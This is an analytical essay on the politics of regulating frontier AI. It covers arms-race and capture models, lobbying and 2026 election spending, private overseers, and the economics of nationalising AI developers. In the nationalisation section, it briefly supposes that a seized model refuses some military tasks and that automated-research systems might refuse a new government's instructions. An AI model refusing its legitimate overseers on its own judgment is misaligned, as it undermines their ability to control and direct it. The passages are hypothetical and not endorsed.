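Many politicians and companies argue that safety rules put a country at too great a disadvantage if its rivals do without them. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that acting on it makes every country less safe.

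Suppose two countries each get a payoff of 8 when both have safety rules. A country that drops its rules loses 4 to accidents and misuse. If its rival keeps its rules, the country also gains a lead worth 6, and the rival loses 6.

| | Rival keeps rules | Rival drops rules |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps rules | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| Country drops rules | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

Each country does better by dropping its rules whatever the other does, so both drop them and get a payoff of 4 instead of the 8 they would each get if both kept them. Neither country could avoid this outcome by keeping its rules on its own.

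Abiri accepts that security matters most but disputes the numbers. If the lead is worth only 3, a country that drops its rules alone gets 8 + 3 − 4 = 7, less than the 8 it gets if both keep them. If its rival has already dropped its rules, the country gets 5 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping them. Safety rules are then in each country's own interest, and no treaty is necessary. The argument depends on whether a temporary lead is worth more than the harm a country does to itself by deregulating.

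Abiri thinks a lead in AI is worth little because capabilities spread fast, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But even a short lead can be valuable in hacking, where the first country with a new model can find and fix its own security flaws, or exploit a rival's, before others catch up. Abiri also argues that good rules do little to slow innovation. Much of the research behind that claim concerns environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to an industry where a company can lose its lead through a few months' delay.

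Abiri lists the harms from deregulation as cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Some of these harms would fall mainly on the country that deregulated, but others would cross borders. If half the damage from an escaped AI system falls on other countries, a government that considers only its own citizens will count only half of it and regulate too little. Abiri's reply is therefore strongest for domestic harms. For harms that cross borders, countries would still need an agreement and a way to check that the others were keeping it.

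Governments have deregulated selectively. Europe postponed its rules on hiring and credit systems but began enforcing its rules on the most advanced models on schedule. The Trump administration fought state AI laws, then restricted foreign access to two models because of their hacking abilities. Both have been more willing to relax rules that protect individuals than controls on dangers to the state. This is what one would expect from Abiri's reply if officials see only dangers to the state as a security problem.

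## Lobbying and the growth of industry influence

In the regulation game, the government's aims were fixed, but companies spend heavily trying to change them. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that an industry usually obtains the regulation it wants, and that the rules work mainly for its benefit. Established companies may even prefer a licence to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, while a licence keeps them out.

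Regulatory capture occurs when rules or their enforcement come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Stigler had in mind strict rules that shut out competitors. An industry can also capture a government by persuading it to pass weak rules, pass none, or leave existing ones unenforced.

### Why small groups win

Most people would lose from a captured rule, yet they don't vote it down. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why large groups often fail to defend themselves. Suppose a rule would save 100 million people $1 each and cost five companies $12 million each. A $2 million campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by 25 percentage points. That would save each company $3 million on average, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign alone, while no citizen would do much to save $1.

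If the same cost were spread across 100 companies, the campaign would save each one only $150,000, and each would wait for another to pay for it. Frontier AI has three leading developers, so they should find it easy to organise, provided they want the same thing.

### What a contribution can buy

*Protection for Sale* (1994), by the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, models how interest groups influence tariffs by giving money to the government. In the model, the government chooses the policy that maximizes C + aW, where C is the money it receives from interest groups, W is public welfare, and a is the weight it gives to welfare relative to contributions.

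Suppose a new AI rule would cost the industry 30 and benefit everyone else by 40, so it adds 10 to public welfare. The industry would pay the government up to 30 to block the rule. Blocking it would lose the government 10a, where a is the weight it puts on public welfare relative to payments, so the industry can block the rule when a is below 3. If supporters of the rule will pay 15, the government compares 30 with 15 + 10a, and the industry succeeds only when a is below 1.5.

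Supporters of the rule can make it more expensive for the industry to block, even when they lose. When a is 1, the industry can block the rule for just over 10 if the rule's supporters offer nothing, but needs just over 25 if they offer 15. If everyone who gained from the rule could organise and offer the full 40, the industry would lose whatever the value of a. In this model, the public loses both because politicians take money and because some groups cannot organise, as Olson argued.

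An industry's spending is a poor measure of its influence. If a were 0.1, the industry could block the rule by spending little more than 1.

When Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi (1999) fitted the model to American trade barriers, they estimated that the government weighted welfare many times more heavily than contributions. If that also holds for AI, money alone could not have blocked the rule in the example. The industry would need something else that politicians value, such as votes or information.

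### Callander's race

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, also considers how industry influence grows over time. For an established technology, a government can impose the best rule before the industry grows strong. Nobody yet knows the best rule for AI, because people learn most about a new technology's effects on society by using it. Officials therefore learn about harms only as the industry grows, and by the time they know what to do, the industry may have grown powerful enough to stop them.

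Market power does not turn automatically into political power. To be powerful in politics, an industry must be organised and able to deliver votes, directly or indirectly. Callander lists four things that decide how many it can deliver:

- numbers, meaning the votes of people who work in the industry or its supply chain
- message, or how much sympathy the public has for the industry
- money
- coverage, meaning whether its votes are in places that matter under the electoral system.

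Frontier developers have plenty of money but few employees. Data centres give the industry a presence in many more districts, although they employ few people once built.

Two curves can illustrate the race. K is the strictest rule that officials know enough to justify, and P is the strictest rule they still have the power to pass. The curves use invented numbers because Callander gives none.

```
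Strictness of the rule
100 | P  P  P                       K
 90 |          P                 K
 80 |             P  P        K
 70 |                      K
 60 |                   X
 50 |                K     P
 40 |             K           P
 30 |          K
 20 |       K                    P
 10 |    K
  0 | K                             P
    +---------------------------------
      0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
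             Size of the industry
```

In this example, K is the strongest rule officials can justify, and P is the strongest they can pass. K is 10 times the industry's size, P is 100 minus the square of its size, and the public gets the lower of the two. When the industry's size is 2, officials could pass almost anything but can justify only a rule of 20. At 9, they know what is needed but can pass only a rule of 19. They do best by acting where the curves cross (X), at a size of about 6.2, which gives a rule of 62. If the industry's political power grew half as fast, they could wait until its size was 7.3 and pass a rule of 73.

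Politics can also lock in a technology too early. The first companies to succeed in the market are also the first to gain political power, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own methods. A newcomer with a different and perhaps better approach may then copy the incumbents' methods to avoid a political fight. Callander regards this as pure waste, whereas companies that stick to a method because they have learned to use it well at least benefit from that experience.

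### Two remedies

One of Callander's remedies is to separate market power from politics by giving AI regulation to an independent agency. A legislature can protect such an agency with procedures that make its powers hard to repeal, such as the 60-vote requirement for most bills in the US Senate. Callander would prefer a new agency, created before the industry misbehaves. A smaller step is to assign AI to one existing agency in advance, so that companies can't seek out the friendliest regulator. The legislature would also have to decide whether lawyers, economists or engineers should run the agency.

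Callander's example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created only after the financial crisis. The remedy has limits, because procedures in Congress offer little protection against a hostile president. In February 2025 the Trump administration ordered the bureau to stop most of its work, although the law that created it remained in force. An industry can also capture the agency that regulates it.

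The other remedy is to regulate the structure of the industry so that no company combines all the sources of political power. Regulators could separate the parts of the industry with the most money from the parts with many jobs and a popular message. Rival companies might then lobby against each other and, in doing so, tell officials what they know about the technology.

Separate companies can still act together. In November 2025, the members of a new AI Infrastructure Coalition included Meta, Microsoft, Google, ExxonMobil, the power company Duke Energy and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Together they had money, jobs and a presence in many states, and no company had to change owners.

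### When waiting is better

Callander contrasts the race with earlier models in which officials keep their power while they learn. Suppose a technology brings benefits worth 20 a year for ten years. It has a 40% chance of also doing harm worth 60 a year, and it takes a year to find out whether it does.

If a laboratory can find out whether the technology is harmful without releasing it, officials should wait a year and approve it only if it is harmless. Waiting is worth 108 on average, compared with 104 for releasing the technology immediately and withdrawing it after a year if it proves harmful. This is the case for precaution that Callander draws from Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's work.

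If only real use reveals the harm, officials learn nothing by delaying release as they do in the laboratory case, and they must choose between 104 and no technology at all. Joshua Gans's model of this situation shows when officials should delay regulation and let the industry grow despite the risk, and when they should even speed up its growth to learn sooner.

Both calculations assume that officials can withdraw the technology after a year. If the industry were certain to stop them, nine more years of a harmful technology would lower the average by 144, and release would be worth −40. In this example, officials should allow release only if they have at least a 28% chance of being able to withdraw the technology later. Gans analyzes reversible and irreversible adoption separately, but in Callander's account, an industry's growth can make a reversible decision irreversible.

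Steven Callander and Hongyi Li study a further problem: developers may already know about the harm. They have little reason to reveal it while they hope to profit from the technology, and in this model the problem gets worse as competition increases. That is hard to reconcile with Callander's hope that a divided industry would tell officials more. Both could be right if companies hide their own faults but expose their rivals'. Faults common to all AI models would then stay hidden, and those may be the most important ones.

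### How AI companies seek influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, to learn how companies influence policy. Most of the experts were in the United States, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of methods and asked which mattered most.

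| Channel | Interviews naming it as important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and events | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Choosing what information to reveal | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Information came up far more often than money as a means of industry influence. For example, companies told officials that regulation would let China win, and they offered their own voluntary safety policies as the starting point for rules. When a congressional staffer argues with a company about technical details, the company usually understands them better.

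The interviews offer limited support for Stigler's version of capture. Most of the experts worried about rules that were too weak, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. An economist among them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars. But another expert suggested that large companies might want their existing practices written into law, so that rivals would have to spend as much.

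That suspicion often falls on Anthropic, which has supported regulation. California's SB 53 is a weak barrier to newcomers because it exempts small companies from its heaviest duties, but it could still impose costs on rivals of Anthropic's size. Wei and colleagues warn that companies also accuse others of capture when doing so serves their interests.

Most of the experts interviewed did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, which makes it hard to agree on when a rule goes against the public interest. The sample was small, and the interviews took place before the AI industry's large election campaigns.

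Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a much more alarming conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, calling capture an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from researchers' existing collection on the subject, and 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the EU's negotiations over its AI Act.

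They found 249 instances. The largest groups concerned public debate and breaking or bending existing laws. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

The results depended heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the existing collection but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. The two people reading each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, though they settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs. Their list includes breaches of copyright and privacy law, which may be serious but don't show that a company has influenced a regulator. The study is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for estimating how much capture there is.

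### Counting the lobbyists

In 2025, 3,570 people lobbied the US federal government on AI, according to *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026). That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% three years earlier. The number of organisations they represented rose from 304 to 1,024.

The count covers lobbyists whose disclosures mentioned artificial intelligence, data centres or autonomous vehicles. It would include a lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year of work on hospital funding, but omit one who lobbied for data centres under the heading of "energy infrastructure".

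Counting each pairing of a lobbyist with a client shows more clearly who was paying. There were 6,110 such pairings in 2025, and companies or their trade groups accounted for 82% of them. The US Chamber of Commerce employed the most lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55). Software and services companies accounted for 1,448 pairings, so most of the lobbying came from other industries, such as health care and finance. Many companies in these industries are customers of AI developers, and they may want rules that place duties on developers rather than on the businesses that use their models.

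*AI's Political Impact* reports slower growth, with the number of firms lobbying on AI-related issues nearly doubling between 2019 and 2025. However, its category also covers science, computing and manufacturing in general, and the paper counts a firm once for each issue it lobbied on. The search by Tanglis and O'Grady is more specific to AI lobbying.

Tanglis and O'Grady blame this lobbying for Congress's failure to regulate AI. Their numbers are consistent with that explanation, but lobbying also increases when legislation looks likely, which could account for the growth. The lobbyists' side also lost badly in 2025, when the Senate refused to block state AI laws.

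Lobbyists may be effective without changing anyone's mind. cainhillier (2026) explains in *Capitol Hill Climbing* that lobbyists tell congressional staff what a definition would do in practice, suggest wording, and report back to clients on which members are sympathetic. Many used to work in Congress. Eight of the largest technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025, which is cheap for companies of their size if it changes even one important clause.

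### The money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who was elected to Congress. They mostly used super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on election campaigns but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors light federal regulation of AI in place of state laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. Its main backers were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, the group copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shared some of its staff. It planned to help friendly candidates in both parties and target a few opponents as a warning to others.

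The rival network, Public First, supports stricter regulation. It had raised $80 million by the summer, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

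| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against | $15 million for |

The win rates are misleading because a donor who backs only safe candidates can have a perfect record without changing any result. Leading the Future put much of its money behind candidates who were almost certain to win, while Public First chose closer races. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* had already noted this difference in March.

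Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the group's attack at first helped Bores get noticed when he was far from the front of a crowded field. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, even though his supporters at Public First had spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future.

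In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The most expensive of these losses was that of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million there, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written major state AI bills.

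### Why heavy spending achieved so little

One explanation is that the industry was divided. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quoted the researcher Molly White, who said the contest mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Grossman–Helpman example, opponents willing to pay 15 halved the range of values of *a* for which the industry could block the rule. Here the two networks spent similar amounts, so each cancelled much of the other's influence.

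A split between the two networks can explain why heavy spending in the primaries had little overall effect. It explains the November results less well, because both networks had largely withdrawn from the general election. An analysis by The Intercept, reported in HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Public First had seldom spent money against the Leading the Future candidates who lost.

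Public hostility better explains that withdrawal. Two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Suppose the industry's contribution of 30 also loses a politician votes worth 20 once the public hears about it. The contribution is then worth only 10 to the politician, and the industry can block the rule only when a is below 1, even if nobody pays to support the rule. Hostility can also spread to donors. After the campaign against Bores, OpenAI employees protested and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million.

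The crypto industry faced less risk of a voter backlash than the AI industry did. Weigel points out that only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, and few voters thought much about it. Fairshake could therefore attack candidates over other subjects without reminding voters of a product they feared. AI data centres, by contrast, were visible, and voters could blame them for their electricity bills.

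Many Republicans would have lost anyway. A Republican consultant quoted in McHugh, Sutton and colleagues' *Big Tech goes down with GOP* named the war with Iran as a leading concern for voters. Public First also backed several Republicans who lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, while Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, kept his seat in Florida. This suggests that party mattered more than a candidate's AI donors.

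Polling evidence conflicts on how much AI mattered to voters. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decisions. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Voters may agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it and still vote as they always do. The best evidence of hostility is that more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres passed. Party loyalty mattered less in those votes.

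A proper test of the spending would compare the losing Republicans backed by Leading the Future with Republicans in similar districts who received nothing from the industry. If both lost the same share of the vote, the money made no difference. If the candidates backed by Leading the Future did worse, the money may have hurt them, though the group might also have chosen them because they were already in trouble.

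### What the donors may still have bought

Election results may be the wrong measure of the industry's influence. A bill must pass both houses and survive a possible presidential veto, so opponents of regulation need far fewer allies to block a bill than supporters need to pass it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even with the 56 seats that Hashim thought possible on the day after the election, Democrats would need four Republican votes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) adds that Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxes, and that hearings are likely to come well before new laws.

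Donors may also hope to influence politicians they never attack. If an $8 million campaign persuades 50 other politicians to avoid the subject of AI, it costs $160,000 per politician. This effect is hard to detect, because a politician who stays silent out of fear looks much like one with no interest in AI. Evidence would have to come from bills that members dropped or weakened after the spending began.

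Donors face a commitment problem too, because they spend before the election and cannot legally buy a particular vote afterwards. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and publicly supported state AI regulation that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal safeguards. The donors' main leverage over such politicians is what they might spend at the next election, and Leading the Future intends to keep spending in 2028.

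The election suggests that P in Callander's race can rise again as an industry grows. AI companies gained money and a presence in more districts, but they lost public sympathy so fast that officials may now have more power to regulate them than in 2024. Data centres were expected to help with coverage, but in many places they turned local voters against the industry. The shift in power could be temporary. The fate of AI bills in the next Congress will show whether voters' hostility outweighs lobbying once the election is over.

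### Private overseers

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, doubts that a government agency is the right remedy for regulatory capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that officials who know less than developers will come to rely on them, even without corruption. Ball worries at least as much about lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who lobby well and whose incomes AI threatens. A single powerful regulator would give them one place to demand limits on AI, such as a rule that a licensed professional must check its answers.

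Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several competing private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. Those that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by other people's misuse of their models, but would lose that protection if they behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Ball expects competing private bodies to hire experts and adopt new tools faster than a government agency would.

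Private overseers can be captured too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities while the banks selling those securities paid their fees. An AI overseer would have even fewer customers. If it certified three leading developers that paid equal fees, it could lose a third of its income by failing one of them. Wei and colleagues list private regulators among the intermediaries through which an industry can influence policy.

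Ball's main safeguard is that the commission can close a negligent overseer, which removes the legal protection of every developer it certified. Suppose a lenient overseer saves a developer 10, while losing the protection would cost it 50. The developer should choose a stricter one if it thinks the chance of closure is above 20%.

That threat works only if the commission would carry it out. If one overseer certified Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, closing it would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had behaved well. The commission might hesitate to do that, and the developers could reasonably expect it to hesitate. Spreading developers among several overseers makes the threat more believable, but it also leaves each overseer with fewer customers and makes it more dependent on each of them. Charging every developer the same levy and letting the commission assign overseers would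 reduce that dependence, but it would also remove the competition that Ball wants.

Ball concedes that overseers' independence is a serious problem because much of the expertise they need is inside the companies. The paper suggests making overseers' staff sell their shares in developers, keeping recent industry employees off overseers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff from the industry. Government agencies use similar rules and would need them for the same reason. The commission could also be captured, since its members would include political appointees. Private governance therefore doesn't remove the problem, although several overseers are harder to capture than one if a developer can't switch to the most lenient one.

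## Partnership, part-ownership and nationalisation

Private overseers would leave the developers independent of the state. A government can also work with a developer, buy part of it or take it over completely.

In the earlier worked example, the government and the developer split 100 into 55 and 45, and a threat of punishment moved the split to 70–30. Suppose the government instead speeds up a power line to the developer's data centre, which makes the agreement worth 130. With the original outside options of 40 and 30, the surplus is 60 and the split is 70–60. The government gets 70 either way, but the developer gets twice as much with help as under threat. However, helping usually costs more than threatening. If the power line cost the government 10, it would end up with 65, so a government that cared only about this one deal would still prefer to threaten.

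### Four kinds of influence

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) object that researchers tend to treat states and AI companies as adversaries. They sort dealings between the two by which side acts and whether the other gains or loses power, and give an example of each combination.

| | The other side gains power | The other side loses power |
|---|---|---|
| A state acts | United States under Trump, 2025 | EU digital laws |
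| A company acts | DeepSeek in China | Meta in the United States and Russia |

US President Donald Trump repealed President Biden's order on AI safety and promoted Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The partners were OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment company MGX, so the government contributed its endorsement more than money. The EU, by contrast, passed laws that raise companies' costs and carry large fines.

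DeepSeek strengthened the Chinese state, as its models avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and Chinese agencies have built them into public services and surveillance systems. Meta's platforms weakened both the American and Russian governments. Russian operatives used them to interfere in the 2016 American election, and Russians used them to share news that their government wanted to suppress, until Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022.

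The Meta case fits poorly because other people did most of the undermining. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they often can't tell whether a company means to weaken a state. They also have no measure of power, and one event can fit two categories. The June 2026 order, for example, cost Anthropic sales but also led the company to promise the government staff and computing power. Predicting an outcome would still require knowing what each side could do if the other refused to cooperate.

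### A bargain over energy, talent and security

Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, propose that the American government and the AI industry deliberately make each other stronger. Buchanan and Collins both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and Buchanan advises AI companies, including Anthropic.

The government would provide three things that developers can't easily buy. The first is electricity. Anthropic estimated that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. Companies would pay for it, but officials would have to speed up permits and grid connections. The second is visas for foreign staff. In a study of research from 2010 to 2021, 70% of the top AI researchers based in the United States were born abroad, yet in September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for applications for the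 main skilled-worker visa. The third is security. The government would share intelligence about foreign hackers and help companies vet recruits, because a spy who copies a model's weights saves a rival the cost of training.

In return, developers would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use their models, explain the technology to officials and expand joint safety testing. Buchanan and Collins compare this arrangement to American railways in the 1800s, which private companies mostly planned and built under government permits and safety standards.

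The bargain would enlarge the surplus, but it has a commitment problem. A power station takes years to build, and a new president can cancel the policy behind it. Buchanan and Collins complain that Trump cancelled much of Biden's energy programme. They expect "constant renegotiation", which is realistic but gives a company little reason to invest first. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out a few months after the article appeared.

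Parts of the bargain have gone ahead anyway. Several developers committed $2.4 billion of computing to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). A deal that benefits both parties can still harm other people, because the surplus in the formula doesn't count effects on people who live near a new power station or people an agency monitors with a new model.

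### When a threat to take over is credible

Suppose a developer is worth V while it stays independent. Let f be the share of that value that survives if the government seizes the company, and K the cost of the seizure in money, lawsuits and lost political support. Seizing the developer is then worth fV − K to the government. Without a deal or a seizure, the government has its outside option, dG, so it would carry out the threat only if

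fV − K > dG, or f > (dG + K)/V.

With V at 100, K at 10 and dG at 40, f has to be more than 0.5. The table also shows the split from Nash's formula, assuming that the owners get nothing in a seizure and otherwise have their usual outside option of 30.

| f | Government's payoff from seizing | Is the threat credible? | Agreed split: government–developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30 | No | 55–45 |
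| 0.6 | 50 | Yes | 75–25 |
| 0.7 | 60 | Yes | 80–20 |
| 0.9 | 80 | Yes | 90–10 |

The government never takes over the company in this example, because a seizure would destroy part of the value and both sides do better by settling. An outsider would see only a private company that gives the government unusually good terms.

It is hard to tell whether the threat of a government takeover has influenced a company, and easy to assume that it has. Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the Trump administration before going ahead with a release. But the government could have delayed that release without owning any of the company, so its control over releases is enough to explain the changes. Better evidence of a takeover threat would be a change in the terms between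 the government and a developer when seizure became easier, for instance after an agency had hired people who could run and retrain the developer's model.

A strong rival can protect a developer from the threat of seizure. At an f of 0.6, the developer gets 25. If a competitor's model raises the government's outside option to 60, seizing the developer for a payoff of 50 is no longer worthwhile. The government and the developer return to ordinary bargaining, and the developer gets 35. In the earlier examples, by contrast, a new rival always made the developer worse off.

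American law raises K because the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. If the government had to pay the owners 30, K would rise to 40 and f would have to exceed 0.8. Even at 0.9, the agreed split would be only 60–40, because the owners would receive 30 if the government took the company. Strict regulation can also count as taking property. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* suggests that forced sharing of models or caps on computing might qualify if they made private development unviable.

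A president may also lack the authority to seize a company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills during the Korean War without Congress's approval. The limits of the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, are less clear. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, found that the Act's ambiguities help both sides and that the government's authority depends on exactly what it demands.

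K falls if a developer is already failing. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. The government would then pay little, and employees would have fewer attractive jobs to leave for. It would also be buying companies that investors had just judged unable to cover their costs.

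### What would survive a seizure

jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by someone who worked for several years on the technical side of a frontier developer, explains why much of a developer's value might not survive a seizure. In the model's terms, jhallard thinks that f is low today.

Much of what a developer knows isn't written down. Training a frontier model involves guesswork, and researchers often can't explain why one experiment worked and another failed. Meta recruited top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still didn't catch up with the leading developers, which suggests that hiring top researchers isn't enough to build a good team.

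Researchers can also resign. California doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and many of the most important researchers are already rich. The government could replace the chief executive, but it couldn't make the staff work 80-hour weeks.

A developer signs very large contracts for computing and relies on future investors to pay for them. If investors fear that the government will seize the company, the developer may be unable to pay even before the government acts.

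jhallard imagines these problems feeding on each other. The government first obtains an existing model, which is out of date within a few months. It demands the newest one, finds that the model itself refuses some military tasks, and forces the developer to retrain it. The work takes twice as long as usual, and a few senior researchers leave. Investors take fright, so the government guarantees the company's debts in exchange for board seats. By the end it controls a developer that is no longer at the frontier.

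The share of a model's value that survives seizure also depends on how long the government needs the model. Suppose the staff leave, and the seized model is worth 100 in the first quarter and loses half its value each quarter after that. An independent developer would have kept providing 100 a quarter. By comparison, the government gets 75% of that value over six months, 47% over a year and 25% over two years. Seizure is therefore more attractive in a short war than in a long rivalry.

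Events since February 2026 give jhallard's account mixed support. Investors did not abandon Anthropic after its clash with the Pentagon. The company's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion in July, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Some investors later lowered their estimate of Anthropic's valuation at listing from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. But OpenAI also had to accept a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of the $1.5 trillion it wanted, according to Arab 48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس": تمويل جديد لـ"أوبن إيه آي* (2026). Anthropic's estimated valuation fell by 25%, and OpenAI's valuation was 17% below its target, so at most a small part of Anthropic's fall looks like a penalty for its quarrels with the government.

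That evidence concerns a lost contract and a temporary export order. The government never forced Anthropic to retrain a model, the point at which jhallard expects serious damage to begin. Investors and staff might therefore react very differently to a seizure.

Resignations are also harder to predict than jhallard suggests. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that an Anthropic researcher quit before the share sale, warning that developers were "gambling with our lives". This confirms that researchers will leave over principle. But someone who thinks private developers are reckless might stay if the government took over to make development more careful.

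Researchers' freedom to resign is worth most when they can find similar work elsewhere. If the government seized one developer, its researchers could join either of the other two leading developers. If it seized all three, many who resigned would have to change careers or move abroad. Seizing all three might therefore preserve more of the developers' value, but it would cost far more and end the competition among them.

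### Whether automation makes seizure easier

jhallard expects employees' leverage to shrink as developers automate their own research. A company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers is fragile. If 15 executives could run it with mostly automated research, it would look more like an arms manufacturer, and the government has long experience of managing those. jhallard thinks the government may simply wait until then.

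Suppose 90% of a developer's value depends on its staff, and departures would destroy 60% of that part. Then the fraction of value that remains, f, is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the threat to seize isn't credible. If automation reduces the part that depends on staff to 50%, f rises to 0.70, and the developer's share of the agreement drops from 45 to 20 without any government action.

AI can now do the kind of research this argument requires, at least in some fields. Unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic have solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. However, a mathematician can check a proof, whereas a developer has to choose between expensive training experiments before knowing which will work. jhallard accepts that the last 50 people in the building might keep their leverage indefinitely.

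Automation could also lower f, because a seized model loses its value faster if rivals improve faster. If it halves in value every month instead of every quarter, only about 17% of the value survives for a year. To avoid that, the government would have to keep the automated research running through the takeover, using systems that the old management had trained and that might refuse the government's instructions. Automation may also raise dG by helping the government's own laboratories build models, and a better outside option makes seizure less attractive.

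So the claim is plausible for the part of f that depends on staff but unproven for f as a whole. One test is to look at the next models a developer releases after senior researchers leave. If those models fall behind by less than models did after similar departures in 2023 and 2024, people have become easier to replace.

### The soft nationalisation forecast

In 2024, *Soft Nationalization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that the US government would gain control over frontier AI through many partial measures and take full ownership only as a last resort. It argued that outright nationalisation would damage innovation, meet enormous legal resistance and probably be unnecessary. The post listed 13 groups of measures, and most groups ranged from mild to drastic.

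| Group | Examples in the forecast | Events by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Early access to models, resident officials | Developers accept reviews of up to 30 days. No known resident officials |
| Management | Board seats, approval of executives | None known |
| Joint projects | Contracts, a national AI agency | Pentagon contracts and the Genesis Mission |
| Limits on development | Approval of large training runs | No approval needed. The NSA reportedly asked for a pause in some research |
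| Limits on customers | Bans on foreign users, approved buyers | Order against Anthropic's models in June. Approved partners for GPT-5.6 |
| Limits on uses | Licences or bans for risky uses | The Pentagon demanded fewer limits |
| Computing | Export controls, caps, state data centres | Chip export controls, loosened for the H200. No caps |
| Staff | Security clearances, travel limits | Restricted staff access to models under review |
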